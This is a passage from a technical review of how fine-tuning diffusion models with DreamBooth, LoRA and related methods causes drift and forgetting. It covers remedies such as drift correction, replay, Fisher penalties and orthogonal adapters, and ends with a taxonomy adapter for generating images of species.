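| ObjectNet (5) | 28.50 | 21.52 | 25.26 | 56.0 |
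| Aircraft (5) | 23.40 | 16.04 | 19.36 | 58.0 |

Accuracy fell on all seven datasets. Fine-tuning a model on five photographs of a lamp or a cat can lower its accuracy on images of food by more than five points. The loss also depends on the subject of the photographs, and on CIFAR-10 the standard deviation between the ten LoRA models was 5.8 points.

The drops of around 60 points are weaker evidence because they all come from datasets with five test photographs per class, where one changed answer moves a class's score by 20 points. Choosing the worst of about 100 classes also selects for bad luck. In one version of the experiment, the average loss on flowers was only 0.7 points, but the worst class still dropped by 42. The 32-point drop on CIFAR-10 is based on 50 photographs per class, so it is better evidence that some classes drop far more than the average. The adapted models also made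 some strange errors, such as labelling vacuum cleaners as microwaves, drills or laptops.

### Changes in colour and texture

An adapted model can still draw a recognisable cow but give it different colours or surroundings. To measure such changes, Laria and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of 18 everyday prompts, such as "face", "cow" and "beach", and for an empty prompt. They plotted the pixels on a chromaticity diagram, a standard map of visible colours that ignores brightness, and calculated the Wasserstein distance between pixels from the base model's images and pixels from the adapted model's. They also used Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which captures texture and content as well as colour. For comparison, they measured the distances between two batches of base-model images generated from different noise.

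| Compared with the base model | Colour distance | KID |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, different noise | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| DreamBooth, LoRA | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.52 | 1.40 |
| SVDiff | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| BOFT | 0.57 | 1.12 |

With DreamBooth, the colour distance was about five times the distance between two batches from the base model. Pedestrians changed most, with a distance of 1.01, compared with about 0.35 for cars and cows. After fine-tuning, the prompt "photo of a car" could produce a different make of car against a different background, even with the same noise.

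When the researchers varied the background colour behind the subject in the training photographs, the colours of unrelated generated images changed too. Fine-tuning a model on five photographs of a malamute on a red sofa could therefore tint the beaches it generates.

Drift was stronger for concepts closely related to the subject, which the researchers tested with synonyms such as "hound" and "puppy". After the model learned one dog, it generated other dogs in fewer breeds and from fewer viewpoints. The malamute's owner would probably notice the damage first in pictures of other dogs.

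### Two targets for the same generated images

DreamBooth's prior preservation is a form of replay, which means mixing old or regenerated images into new training. Before fine-tuning, the base model generates ordinary images of the subject's class. Let x be a photograph of the new dog, with the prompt c ("a [V] dog"), and let y be a generated image, with the prompt b ("a dog"). The program blends x with noise e at level t, and y with noise n at level s. Leaving out the weights for different noise levels, the loss is

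prior preservation: L = average of || e - f_new(x_t, t, c) ||^2 + λ || n - f_new(y_s, s, b) ||^2

Laria and colleagues propose a small change, which they call drift correction:

drift correction: L = average of || e - f_new(x_t, t, c) ||^2 + λ || f_base(y_s, s, b) - f_new(y_s, s, b) ||^2

The generated images are the same as in prior preservation, but the adapted model has to match the base model's estimate of the noise instead of the true noise.

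Prior preservation prevents much of the loss in accuracy, even with few generated images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 63.24% without any generated images, but only to 76.10% with 50. Using 2,000 raised it only slightly further, to 77.12%, which is still about 4.5 points below the base model.

*Preserve and Personalize* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) argues that prior preservation protects only the subject's class. In its demonstration with clusters of two-dimensional points, the replayed cluster partly survived and the others did not. The CIFAR-10 results are more encouraging, because training on generated images of lamps or cats evidently also protected some of the model's ability to generate trucks and frogs.

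The source of the images used for prior preservation affects the results. *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025) reports that using outside photo collections led to artifacts, because the collections differed too much from what Stable Diffusion associates with the class word. This agrees with Zhong and colleagues' finding that generated images worked better for retention than real ImageNet photographs.

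Replay also has drawbacks. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that prior preservation visibly worsened pictures of ordinary class members on some datasets. In Ruiz and colleagues' test, it lowered the score for likeness to the subject from 0.712 to 0.684.

Drift correction should work better than prior preservation. The adapted model starts out identical to the base model, so the drift-correction term is zero at first and grows only if the model drifts. The prior-preservation term is never zero, because no denoiser can estimate the noise perfectly. It keeps pushing the weights towards whatever lowers the error on its 200 images, so long training could lead the model to copy them. Drift correction instead uses the base model's estimate, which reflects everything the noisy picture might have been, according to that model's original training.

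Training with both terms in the loss function gave 80.98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 69.07% on food, recovering 89% and 64% of the lost accuracy. Across the seven datasets, it recovered about four fifths. Drift correction alone did almost as well, with 80.60% on CIFAR-10 and 68.79% on food. The combined loss function also cut the colour distance from 0.56 to 0.30 and KID from 1.41 to 0.27.

Twenty-four people compared pictures from models adapted with and without drift correction, and 66% of the time they chose the corrected one as closer to the base model's picture. Likeness to the new subject rose slightly, from 0.424 to 0.428, while the match to the prompt fell from 0.790 to 0.780. Part of the advantage may come from the weight λ, which was 10 for drift correction and 1 for prior preservation. Drift correction also adds an extra pass through the base model to each training step.

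### An average loss close to zero

When *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested DreamBooth again with another classifier, most of the average loss disappeared. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the change in accuracy, in percentage points, across models adapted to ten subjects.

| Base model | CIFAR-10 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | +0.96 ± 7.95 | -2.88 ± 12.21 |
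| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | -2.22 ± 5.73 | -0.74 ± 10.91 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | +0.84 ± 8.88 | -0.21 ± 10.72 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of 18.9 points in a single class, comes from SPM, a method for removing a concept, rather than from these models. The researchers tested SPM on a model adapted to stop drawing nudity.

The new classifier simplifies one that Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed for speed in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification*. Their program generates 240 images per class and fits a multidimensional bell curve to the images' DINOv2 features. It then assigns a photograph to the class whose curve best fits the photograph's features, which takes 0.03 seconds on ImageNet. *DriftScope* just averages the CLIP features of the 240 images to make one prototype per class, then assigns a photograph to the class with the most similar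 prototype.

The two classifiers test different abilities. In the 2024 test, the adapted denoiser has to process each real photograph, and the answer depends on small differences between its errors. In the 2026 test, the adapted model only generates pictures, and CLIP recognises them. If a third of the model's frogs came out as toads, the average of 240 images would still be mostly frog, so the test could easily miss the damage. CLIP features also capture little about texture. The denoising test may exaggerate the damage, since fine-tuning could change those small differences between errors without visibly harming the pictures.

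The choice of classifier could therefore explain the gap, but the gap is smaller than it looks. With ten models and a standard deviation of 12.21, the standard error of the mean is 12.21 / √10, or about 3.9 points. The loss of 2.88 points on flowers is therefore compatible with both no loss and the 3.39 points from 2024. Only CIFAR-10 shows a real contrast for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a loss of 5.68 points in one study and a gain of 0.96 in the other. The studies also used different subjects, and the later set included a sofa, a ring and a toy unicorn. Running both classifiers on the same adapted models would show whether the choice of classifier explains the gap.

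Laria and colleagues describe the large standard deviations as spread between adapted models, so the figures don't directly support their interpretation that most classes are unaffected and a few are badly damaged. With a mean near zero, a spread that wide implies that some models lost ten points or more on flowers while others gained about as much. Some of this could be noise from generating new prototypes. Repeating the test with fresh images from the unmodified base model would measure that noise, but the table lists no such control.

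Another test did include a control for random noise. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits image features into separate visual concepts, to measure how strongly each concept appeared across 10,000 prompts. Changing only the noise had almost no effect, but most adapted models showed large shifts in some concepts. This is better evidence that drift is real and affects some concepts more than others, although a concept can become less common without the model losing the ability to draw it.

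The DriftScope tool searches for the words that fine-tuning has affected most. Given a phrase such as "a photo of a ...", it looks for the word that maximises the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the picture responds to each word. After Stable Diffusion 3.5 was fine-tuned on one dog, the top words were "bible", "dragon", "car", "report" and "devil".

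These lists of most affected and most stable words are not yet reliable for this model. Across the subjects tested, images for the words listed as most affected had an average CLIP similarity of 0.81 to the base model's images, the same as images for the words listed as most stable. After the model learned a particular car, "girl", "woman", "man" and "boy" appeared in both lists. The tool separated the words somewhat better on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the average similarity was 0.81 for the most affected words and 0.85 for the most stable.

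### Does training fewer weights prevent forgetting?

The best evidence for light fine-tuning comes from the 2024 experiment. DreamBooth reduced accuracy by an average of 8.0 points across the seven datasets when it trained every weight, and by 4.0 points with LoRA. However, Laria and colleagues list no likeness scores for the fully fine-tuned models, so the LoRA models may have forgotten less partly because they learned less. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, LoRA reproduced its subjects less accurately than full fine-tuning.

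Among light methods, too, the number of trained weights is a poor predictor of how much a model loses. SVDiff adjusts only singular values, yet it had the largest colour drift. The 2024 paper seems to list the accuracies of SVDiff and BOFT under the wrong column headings. Matching them to the datasets they fit implies average losses of 3.3 points for SVDiff and 4.2 for BOFT, about the same as LoRA's.

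Zhong and colleagues looked at the weights themselves. They computed the squared distance that each method's trainable weights had moved:

squared distance = || new weights - old weights ||^2

DiffFit trains only 0.12% of the weights, but their total squared change was 2.42 times that for full fine-tuning. In ordinary distance, the weights moved √2.42, or about 1.56, times as far. Full fine-tuning spreads its movement over about 812 times as many weights, so a typical weight trained by DiffFit moved √(2.42 × 812), or about 44, times as far as one trained by full fine-tuning. DiffFit's learning rate was ten times as high, so a large movement per weight is not surprising.

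This shows that training few weights can still move a model far from where it started. It doesn't show that DiffFit forgot more, although Zhong and colleagues suggest so when they call the result a heavy distortion of the original knowledge. If two consecutive layers each multiply their input by 1, and training changes the factors to 2 and 0.5, the squared distance is 1.25 but the output is the same. Changes to different kinds of weight also aren't comparable, because one DiffFit scale factor rescales a row of at least 1,152 ordinary weights. Elastic weight consolidation uses a fuller version of the measure, which counts each change according to its importance for the old task, but Zhong and colleagues used the plain distance.

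Kim and colleagues connect weights and outputs in one direction. Assuming that the denoiser's output changes smoothly with its weights, they prove that

KL(p_old || p_new) ≤ C || new weights - old weights ||

where p_old and p_new are the distributions of images that the two models generate, KL measures the difference between them, and C is a constant. A small movement therefore limits drift, while a large movement proves nothing. The limit is also useful only if C is not enormous, and nobody knows its value for a real image model.

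The theorem does suggest adding the squared distance to the training loss as a penalty, a precaution that takes little compute and needs no generated images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised DreamBooth's likeness score from 0.603 to 0.639 and its prompt score from 0.279 to 0.298, and more than halved the training time. However, those scores describe pictures of the new subject and don't measure what the model retained elsewhere.

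Research on forgetting outside image generation also gives reason to distrust weight distances. In *RL's Razor* (2025), measures of weight change predicted forgetting with scores of 0.34 to 0.58, where 1 would be perfect. The KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task scored 0.96. The link between KL divergence and forgetting did not hold consistently in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a study of language models. A larger divergence went with more forgetting on one task and often with less on another, though each comparison had only six results. The safest approach for an image model is to test its old abilities directly.

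### Switching the adapter off

Switching off the LoRA update BA restores the base model exactly, including everything the adapted model seemed to have forgotten. Full fine-tuning is just as reversible if the user keeps a copy of the original weights, but it takes far more storage than LoRA.

The guarantee applies only while the adapter is off. A service could switch it on just for prompts that contain the new word, which would protect all other prompts. But someone who asks for a fidget spinner on a café table needs the adapter for the whole picture, so the altered model also draws the table and the café. Adding only half of BA would usually reduce the drift, but it would also weaken the adapter's effect on the spinner.

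Textual Inversion leaves the denoiser unchanged, so any prompt without the new word gives exactly the same picture as before when the starting noise is the same.

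## Can one model learn many new categories in sequence?

When a model is adapted to several categories in sequence, each round of training can overwrite what it learned in earlier rounds, on top of the drift that a single adaptation causes. For example, if the malamute's owner adapts a model to the dog in January, a new cat in March and a favourite teapot in June, the later rounds may damage the model's ability to generate the dog. Continual learning aims to keep the model able to generate every category it has learned, even if the images of earlier ones are no longer available.

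*Continual Diffusion* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this setting for text-to-image models. Their example is a phone app that learns a user's family and pets over time without keeping the photographs. When they trained Custom Diffusion on ten concepts in sequence, it lost much of its ability to draw the early ones.

Most later experiments also teach Stable Diffusion particular pets, toys or faces, so its pretraining already covered the broad class. The experiments with categories that are certain to be unseen use small models trained from scratch, where the researchers control all the data. These models have learned far less than Stable Diffusion before the new categories are added, so the results may not apply to it.

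### Calculating average forgetting

Researchers score each category right after the model learns it and again at the end of the sequence. With made-up similarity scores, where higher is better, the owner's three rounds might look like this:

| | Malamute | Cat | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 80 | – | – |
| After round 2 | 71 | 78 | – |
| After round 3 | 62 | 74 | 79 |

The malamute score has fallen by 80 − 62 = 18 points and the cat score by 78 − 74 = 4, so the average forgetting is (18 + 4) / 2 = 11. This average leaves out the teapot because it was learned last and has had no time to be forgotten. Some papers include the last category as a zero, which gives 22 / 3, or about 7.3. For FID, where lower is better, forgetting is the final score minus the earlier one.

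The forgetting score should be reported with the final quality, because a model that learned none of the categories would also show no forgetting. Here the final average is (62 + 74 + 79) / 3, or about 71.7.

### Replaying earlier images

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which means training again on stored images from earlier rounds. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) tests this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five object types in sequence: dog, toy, cat, backpack and plushie. Training updates the whole denoiser for up to 800 steps per type, and half of the loss comes from replayed examples.

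The experiment compares two ways of storing those examples. A 512 × 512 photograph takes about 3 megabytes, while the compressed grid that Stable Diffusion trains on takes about 64 kilobytes. A 30-megabyte budget therefore holds 10 photographs or 480 grids. The table shows average forgetting in points of CLIP similarity, over ten runs.

| Method | Memory | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | – | 16.2 |
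| 10 photographs | 30 MB | 13.6 |
| 100 photographs | 300 MB | 7.3 |
| 480 grids | 30 MB | 4.8 |
| 4,800 grids | 300 MB | 2.2 |
| All five types trained together | – | 0.3 |

After the model learned cats without replay, it produced a good picture of a cat when asked for the dog. Replaying 480 grids kept the dogs recognisable and about as varied as those from joint training.

However, each object type had only 8 to 15 distinct photographs, paired with 20 prompts. The four earlier types therefore had at most 60 photographs in total, and 480 entries could hold each one eight times. The successful version probably kept nearly all the old data, while ten photographs were only a small sample of it. The storage comparison also favors the grids, because its figure of 3 megabytes is for an uncompressed picture stored as 32-bit numbers, and an ordinary JPEG would be many times smaller.

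Since the autoencoder is frozen, a stored grid provides the same training example as its photograph. The advantage of storing grids is that more examples fit in memory. The grids for five photographs of a malamute take about 320 kilobytes, so there is little need to delete them to save memory, though there may be privacy reasons to do so.

The choice of replayed examples also matters. Replaying the stored grids most similar to the current training images raised forgetting to 18.5 points, which was worse than using no replay. Choosing grids at random worked much better, presumably because it covered more of each earlier category.

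### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation needs no old images. After each round, it estimates how much each change to the weights would harm the old task, then penalises harmful changes in the next round:

penalty = (λ/2) (θ - θ_old)^T F (θ - θ_old)

Here θ holds the current weights, θ_old holds the weights from the end of the old task, and λ sets the penalty's strength. F, the Fisher matrix, is the average of g g^T, where g is the gradient of the loss for one training example. A full F has one entry for every pair of weights, far too many to store, so the usual version keeps only the diagonal. The diagonal measures each weight's importance separately but ignores interactions between weights.

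*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* replaces the diagonal with a single direction. At high noise, a good denoiser does little more than rescale its input, so the gradients for different images point in almost the same direction, μ. The penalty becomes

(λ/2) c (μ · (θ - θ_old))^2

where c is a constant estimated from the gradients. Suppose that a model has two weights and μ points along (1, 1). Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves μ · (θ - θ_old) at zero, so the penalty is zero. The diagonal version would penalise both changes, although their effects on the old task cancel. In a model small enough for its full F to fit in memory, the diagonal missed nearly all of F's structure at every noise level. The single direction captured much more of it at medium and high noise.

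The main experiments train small denoisers from scratch on 32 × 32 images. They train on CIFAR-10's ten classes in five rounds of two, and on ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 20 rounds of 50. Some versions also replay images generated by the previous model and train the new model to match the previous model's noise estimates on them, as in drift correction.

| Method | CIFAR-10, final FID | CIFAR-10, forgetting | ImageNet, final FID | ImageNet, forgetting |
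|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 115.4 | 72.5 | 265.9 | 67.9 |
| Single-direction penalty | 120.0 | 77.4 | 74.3 | 41.3 |
| Replay | 61.2 | 16.6 | 69.0 | 46.2 |
| Replay and diagonal penalty | 72.6 | 17.9 | 73.8 | 25.8 |
| Replay and single-direction penalty | 50.5 | 7.4 | 48.5 | 15.2 |
| All classes trained together | 23.3 | – | 11.7 | – |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty alone didn't help. It keeps the weights near a solution for the old classes, but there may be no good solution nearby for the new ones. Replay moves the weights toward values that suit both, and the penalty then helps keep them there. But on ImageNet, the penalty alone greatly improved the final FID.

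Replay from generated images works less well over long sequences, because each model trains on images its predecessor generated, including the mistakes, and then generates the images for its successor. On ImageNet, replay alone began to deteriorate sharply after about ten rounds. The combined method held up better but took about 70 hours on an H200 graphics processor, compared with 24 for the penalty alone. It also generated 5,000 images for each CIFAR-10 class, as many as the real training set contains. Even the best sequential result has more than twice the FID of joint training on CIFAR-10 and about four times the FID on ImageNet.

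### From penalties on adapters to selected weights

C-LoRA, the method that Smith and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures importance without gradients. It adds a new LoRA to Stable Diffusion's cross-attention key and value matrices for each concept and keeps the earlier ones in place. If D_k is the full-size update BA for concept k, the penalty for concept t is

sum over all weights of ( |D_1 + ... + D_(t-1)| × D_t )^2

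If the earlier adapters changed a weight by 0.5, changing it by another 0.2 adds a penalty of (0.5 × 0.2)^2 = 0.01. A weight that they didn't change can move without penalty. But earlier changes of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel, so the formula can treat a weight that two concepts depend on as unused. C-LoRA also gives each concept a random new word and leaves the class noun out of the prompt, because words such as "person" made concepts overwrite each other.

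Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, argue that as concepts accumulate, C-LoRA's penalty eventually leaves a new adapter few weights it can change freely. Their method, Concept Neuron Selection, trains only a small set of weights for each concept.

The "neurons" are individual weights in the same key and value matrices. A captioning model describes each photograph of the new concept, and the program scores every weight by its absolute value times the strength of the caption feature it multiplies. The program keeps the weights that score in the top 30% of their row for every photograph. About 53% of the selected weights were selected regardless of the prompt, so they probably serve image generation in general. The program therefore excludes weights that it also selects for 20 unrelated prompts and trains the rest.

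Two concepts can still share weights. A penalty pulls each shared weight towards both its value before the current round and its value in the base model. The penalty is important for similar subjects, because the photographs affect the selection of weights only through their captions. Two malamutes with similar captions would share most of their weights.

Liao and colleagues tested their method on three sets of seven concepts with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its average CLIP similarity to the reference photographs was 74.9, compared with 71.8 for their own version of C-LoRA. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 73.2, and dropping the penalty gave 73.1, so the choice of weights and the penalty each added less than two points. The match to the prompt improved more, from 66.1 with C-LoRA to 77.0. But they generated 50 images for each prompt and scored only the best, so a model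 that draws the right dog only one time in ten would still score well.

### Keeping new adapters out of the way

When several LoRAs stay active in one model, an adapter for one concept also responds to requests for another. Let x be a layer's input for the first concept. With two adapters, the output is

W_0 x + B_1 A_1 x + B_2 A_2 x

The last term is unwanted crosstalk. Parsa, Simsar and colleagues (2026) explain in *SeqLoRA* why a common remedy is to make the rows of A_2 orthogonal (at right angles) to those of A_1, so that the adapters respond to different patterns in the input. This reduces crosstalk but doesn't eliminate it. If A_1 reads the first number in the input and A_2 reads the second, their patterns are orthogonal, yet the input (3, 1) activates both.

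Residual-space adaptation is meant to choose patterns that earlier concepts seldom activate. Liu, Simsar and colleagues (2026) apply it to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Continual Concept Personalization in Diffusion Models via Residual-Space Adaptation*. Before training on a new concept, they run noisy images of it through the model and record the inputs to each layer. They remove the directions already used for earlier concepts, then take the strongest remaining directions as the rows of A. They keep A fixed and train only B. They give a higher rank to layers whose inputs contain more new information.

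The researchers trained a model on 101 concepts in sequence without replay, and repeated the experiment three times. They measured likeness with DreamSim, a combination of networks tuned to human judgments of similarity. They averaged their forgetting score over all 101 concepts, so adding it to the final average likeness gives the average likeness right after each concept was learned.

| How A is set | Likeness right after learning | Final likeness | Forgetting |
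|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | 0.676 | 0.639 | 0.037 |
| Random and fixed | 0.641 | 0.644 | −0.003 |
| Orthogonal and fixed | 0.641 | 0.644 | −0.002 |
| Residual space, fixed | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.000 |

Ordinary LoRA learned each concept best but also forgot the most. The other methods matched each concept less closely at first but retained what they learned, so their final lead in likeness is only about 0.005 to 0.011, much smaller than one would expect from the difference in forgetting. Fixing LoRA's A matrix at random values prevented forgetting as well as the more elaborate methods did, although residual-space adaptation kept a small lead in likeness.

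The method can also run out of input directions for new concepts. A layer that receives 768 numbers, as Stable Diffusion's cross-attention key and value matrices do, has at most 768 mutually orthogonal input directions. If each concept used ten, the 77th would exhaust them. In a version of the method with a looser limit on new directions, the key and value layers ran out around the 77th or 78th concept. The last 20 concepts had an average likeness of 0.634, compared with 0.645 for all 101. A stricter limit avoided the problem and gave the scores in the table. Training only the cross-attention key and value matrices cut the number of trained parameters by 72% and barely changed the final likeness (0.648).

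SeqLoRA trains both LoRA matrices, A and B, while keeping each new A orthogonal to all earlier ones. Parsa and colleagues tested it on 8 to 101 concepts and reported better likeness than methods that merge separate adapters through an extra optimisation step. Those methods ran out of memory with larger numbers of concepts.

*CLASP* (2026) keeps the model's size fixed in another way. It trains one additional network to generate the LoRA for any concept from a short code, and penalises changes in the LoRAs it generates for earlier concepts. On ten concepts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, its average forgetting was 0.006 in DINO similarity. But in a longer sequence, the first ten concepts had lost 0.060 after fifty rounds. An older method that penalises changes in a model's outputs lost 0.165.

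### Learning the concepts together after all

If the images of every concept are still available, a model need not learn the concepts one after another. Kaushik, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Less by Learning Together through Concept Consolidation*, first train a separate LoRA for each concept. In a second pass, a small transformer estimates how relevant the other concepts are to the current prompt, and these estimates set how strongly training pushes the current adapter away from each of the others. The second pass reuses the training images, so the method doesn't address the strict setting in which earlier images are no longer available.

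On ten concepts with three to five images each, they list these average CLIP similarities to the reference photographs:

| Method | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 73.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 75.9 |
| C-LoRA | 76.9 |
| CIDM, a method from 2024 | 78.0 |
| Joint consolidation | 79.8 |

More than half of the lead over CIDM comes from a single concept, whose score rose from 73.7 to 85.3. The average gain across the other nine concepts is 0.9 points. Joint consolidation also stayed ahead of CIDM in a test with up to 30 concepts.

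CIDM and joint consolidation both keep a LoRA for every concept. At generation time, they blend the adapters according to how well the prompt matches each concept's stored words. Part of their success therefore comes from storing the adapters separately, which is the simplest alternative to continual learning.

### One adapter per category

Saving each adapter unchanged prevents forgetting. In the 101-concept experiment, if Liu and colleagues saved each ordinary LoRA and, for each concept, switched on only the adapters trained up to that point, they would recover the average likeness of 0.676. No method in their table reaches that score at the end of the sequence.

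*CLASP* reports that its generated LoRAs preserved likeness better than independently trained ones on ten concepts, so separate training is not always best. But separate adapters are easy to add, replace or delete. At the usual file sizes for FLUX, a hundred of them take 1 to 20 gigabytes, which is a lot for a phone but not for a server.

The program also has to choose the right adapter. This is a simple lookup if the user includes the category's new word or class label. But if someone asks for "my dog" and the collection contains three dogs, the program needs more information. Without it, the program may produce the wrong dog even if every adapter works perfectly.

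Smith and colleagues rejected separate adapters for a different reason. They argued that a user may want a grandparent and a new pet in the same picture, which single-concept adapters could not produce. Later methods can combine adapters, but with some loss of likeness.

Tsoumplekas, Bounareli and Argyriou (2026), in *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting*, tested this with 11 LoRAs for characters, clothing, backgrounds, objects and styles. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and combined two to five adapters per picture. Adding up all the weight updates would cause crosstalk, so they compared two methods that keep the adapters apart. One switches between them, using a single adapter at each denoising step. The other runs every adapter at every step and averages the guided noise estimates:

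combined estimate = w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + ... + w_N e_N

Here e_i is the guided estimate with adapter i, and the weights w_i add up to 1. Earlier versions of both methods treated all adapters equally. Tsoumplekas and colleagues give more steps or more weight to adapters whose trigger words matter more to the prompt. Their switching method also reserves the last five of 100 steps for the character, because facial details form late. At each step, averaging needs a separate set of denoiser passes for each adapter, while switching needs only one set.

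They cropped each concept out of the generated pictures and compared it with reference photographs. A face-recognition network measured the likeness of the characters, and DINOv2 features measured the likeness of all the concepts. With the weighted switching method, the scores on a 100-point scale were:

| Adapters in use | Face likeness | Likeness of all concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (character only) | 55.1 | – |
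| 2 | 53.6 | 54.2 |
| 3 | 53.3 | 51.6 |
| 4 | 52.6 | 49.1 |
| 5 | 52.7 | 48.0 |

The faces changed little, but the other concepts evidently degraded more. In a comparison of five methods, 16 people chose the weighted switching method's picture 47% of the time, far more often than any other. But the experiment supplies the right adapters for every prompt, so it doesn't test adapter selection. It also combines a character, a coat and a painting style, which interfere less than two similar subjects would. Parsa and colleagues say interference is worst among similar concepts such as faces, whose adapters tend to change the weights in nearly the same directions.

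Newer methods try to combine the adapters inside the network instead. *SSR-Merge* (2026) stacks the A matrices of several LoRAs, places their B matrices side by side, and inserts a small matrix R between them:

update = [B_1 B_2] R [A_1; A_2]

If R is the identity matrix, this is the plain sum B_1 A_1 + B_2 A_2, and the crosstalk remains. *SSR-Merge* computes an R that first separates the overlapping signals and then sends each to its own B matrix, without retraining any adapter.

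For two dogs in one picture, however, the model also has to keep track of which dog is where. *MORE* (2026) describes two methods for FLUX that use the base model's early attention maps to find each subject's region, then apply or blend the LoRAs by region. *MORE* itself merges a large collection of adapters once, then selects which parts of the merged adapter to use at each step and each position in the image. One region can then use the malamute's adapter while another uses the cat's.

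## Does adaptation scale to thousands of categories, including absent ones?

Training one adapter per category is practical for a hundred categories, but the 200,000 species in a large biological image collection would require 200,000 training runs and, at 10 megabytes per LoRA, about 2 terabytes of storage. Many of those species have only one photograph, and a LoRA can't be trained for a species with none. A single adapter for all the species could avoid both problems if it receives a description of each one that contains information about its appearance.

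### One adapter for 200,000 species

*TaxaAdapter* (2026) describes each species using BioCLIP 2, a network that learned to match photographs of organisms with their names. BioCLIP 2 turns the text of a species' full classification into 768 numbers. For Brewer's sparrow, that text runs from the kingdom Animalia through the family Passerellidae to the genus Spizella and the species name breweri. Training moved the numbers for each name closer to those for photographs of the species, so species that look alike tend to have similar numbers.

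The base model is Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both it and BioCLIP stay frozen. A small trainable layer converts the description into a form the denoiser can use, and every cross-attention layer gets an extra pair of key and value matrices to read it:

output = attention(Q, K_text, V_text) + λ · attention(Q, K_taxa, V_taxa)

The ordinary prompt still passes through the original text attention. Setting λ to 0 restores the base model's behavior. The main tests use a λ of 1, but 0.5 works better when the prompt also asks for a particular setting or style. Training uses the ordinary denoising loss and adjusts about 22 million weights, equal to 2.6% of the number in the denoiser.

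The researchers trained separate versions on three collections. One has 500,000 images of 10,000 species of plants, animals and fungi, and another has 95,000 images of 17,400 fish species. The largest, TreeOfLife-1M, has a million images of more than 200,000 species, or about five images per species. Training on the fish took one day on four H100 processors, or about 20 seconds of one processor's time per species, compared with six days for full fine-tuning.

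The researchers used a classifier built on DINOv2 features to check whether the pictures show the right species. The table covers 1,103 species from the 10,000-species collection, one from each family.

| Model | Correct species | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.2% | 31.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 1.8% | 74.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA | 30.7% | 15.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the taxonomy adapter | 61.4% | 13.3 |

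The classifier recognises only 72% of real validation photographs, so 61% is a strong result. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one ordinary LoRA raised accuracy from 1.2% to 30.7%, although *TaxaAdapter* describes the gains from LoRA as marginal. A shared LoRA can therefore learn many species from their names alone.

The comparison with unadapted models is a little unfair, because few captions on the web contain a full biological classification. On 500 species from TreeOfLife-1M, FLUX.1-dev got 12.4% right with classifications as prompts and 21.3% with common names. The taxonomy adapter got 62.0%. Written descriptions of each species' appearance also raised FLUX's accuracy on the 1,103 species, but only to 11.7%.

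Much of the adapter's advantage comes from BioCLIP. In a test on 650 birds, replacing it with CLIP's text encoder raised FID from 17.08 to 29.16. But replacing Stable Diffusion's own text encoder with BioCLIP gave an FID of 74.60 even with LoRA training, worse than the unadapted model's 55.38, because the denoiser had been trained to use CLIP's output.

### When a species has one photograph

For 5,000 species from TreeOfLife-1M with very few training images, the FIDs were:

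| Training images per species | Taxonomy adapter | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 32.19 | 43.44 | 68.66 | 89.87 |
| Fewer than five | 35.43 | 43.07 | 71.42 | 80.24 |

FID pools the images of all species, so these scores give little evidence of whether the adapter drew the right species. The researchers report no accuracy here because one or two photographs per species are too few to train a reliable classifier.

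FLUX's poor FID may also reflect photographic style more than biological accuracy. The researchers suggest that it produces polished portraits, while the collection shows organisms in varied poses and places. On the 500-species test, FLUX covered 6% of the variety in the real images, compared with 33% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it generated the right species more often.

### Fifty-one birds and the word "unseen"

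The CUB bird collection contains 51 species that are missing from the 10,000-species training set. An adapter trained on that set generated images of these species from their classifications alone.

| Model | Correct species | Correct species in top five | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 9.6% | 25.9% | 36.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 8.2% | 23.9% | 44.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 6.7% | 20.4% | 60.3 |
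| Taxonomy adapter | 38.8% | 68.2% | 42.4 |

The adapter was four times as accurate as its base model but had a worse FID, so it would have looked like a failure if judged by FID alone.

However, the adapter's training data is only one of three places where these birds could have appeared. BioCLIP had trained on 16 of the 51 species. The adapter got 59.4% right on those 16 and 29.4% on the other 35. Plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 also dropped, from 15.0% to 7.1%, so the adapter was about four times as accurate as its base model on both groups. The adapter may have done better on the 16 birds because they are better known or easier to tell apart, rather than because BioCLIP had trained on them.

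All 35 species had relatives in the adapter's training set, 14 in the same genus and 21 only in the same family. The paper doesn't give separate scores for these two groups, which would show how well the method handles more distant relatives. The researchers checked that the species were absent from the training set by comparing classifications as text, which can miss a match when biologists have moved a species to another genus.

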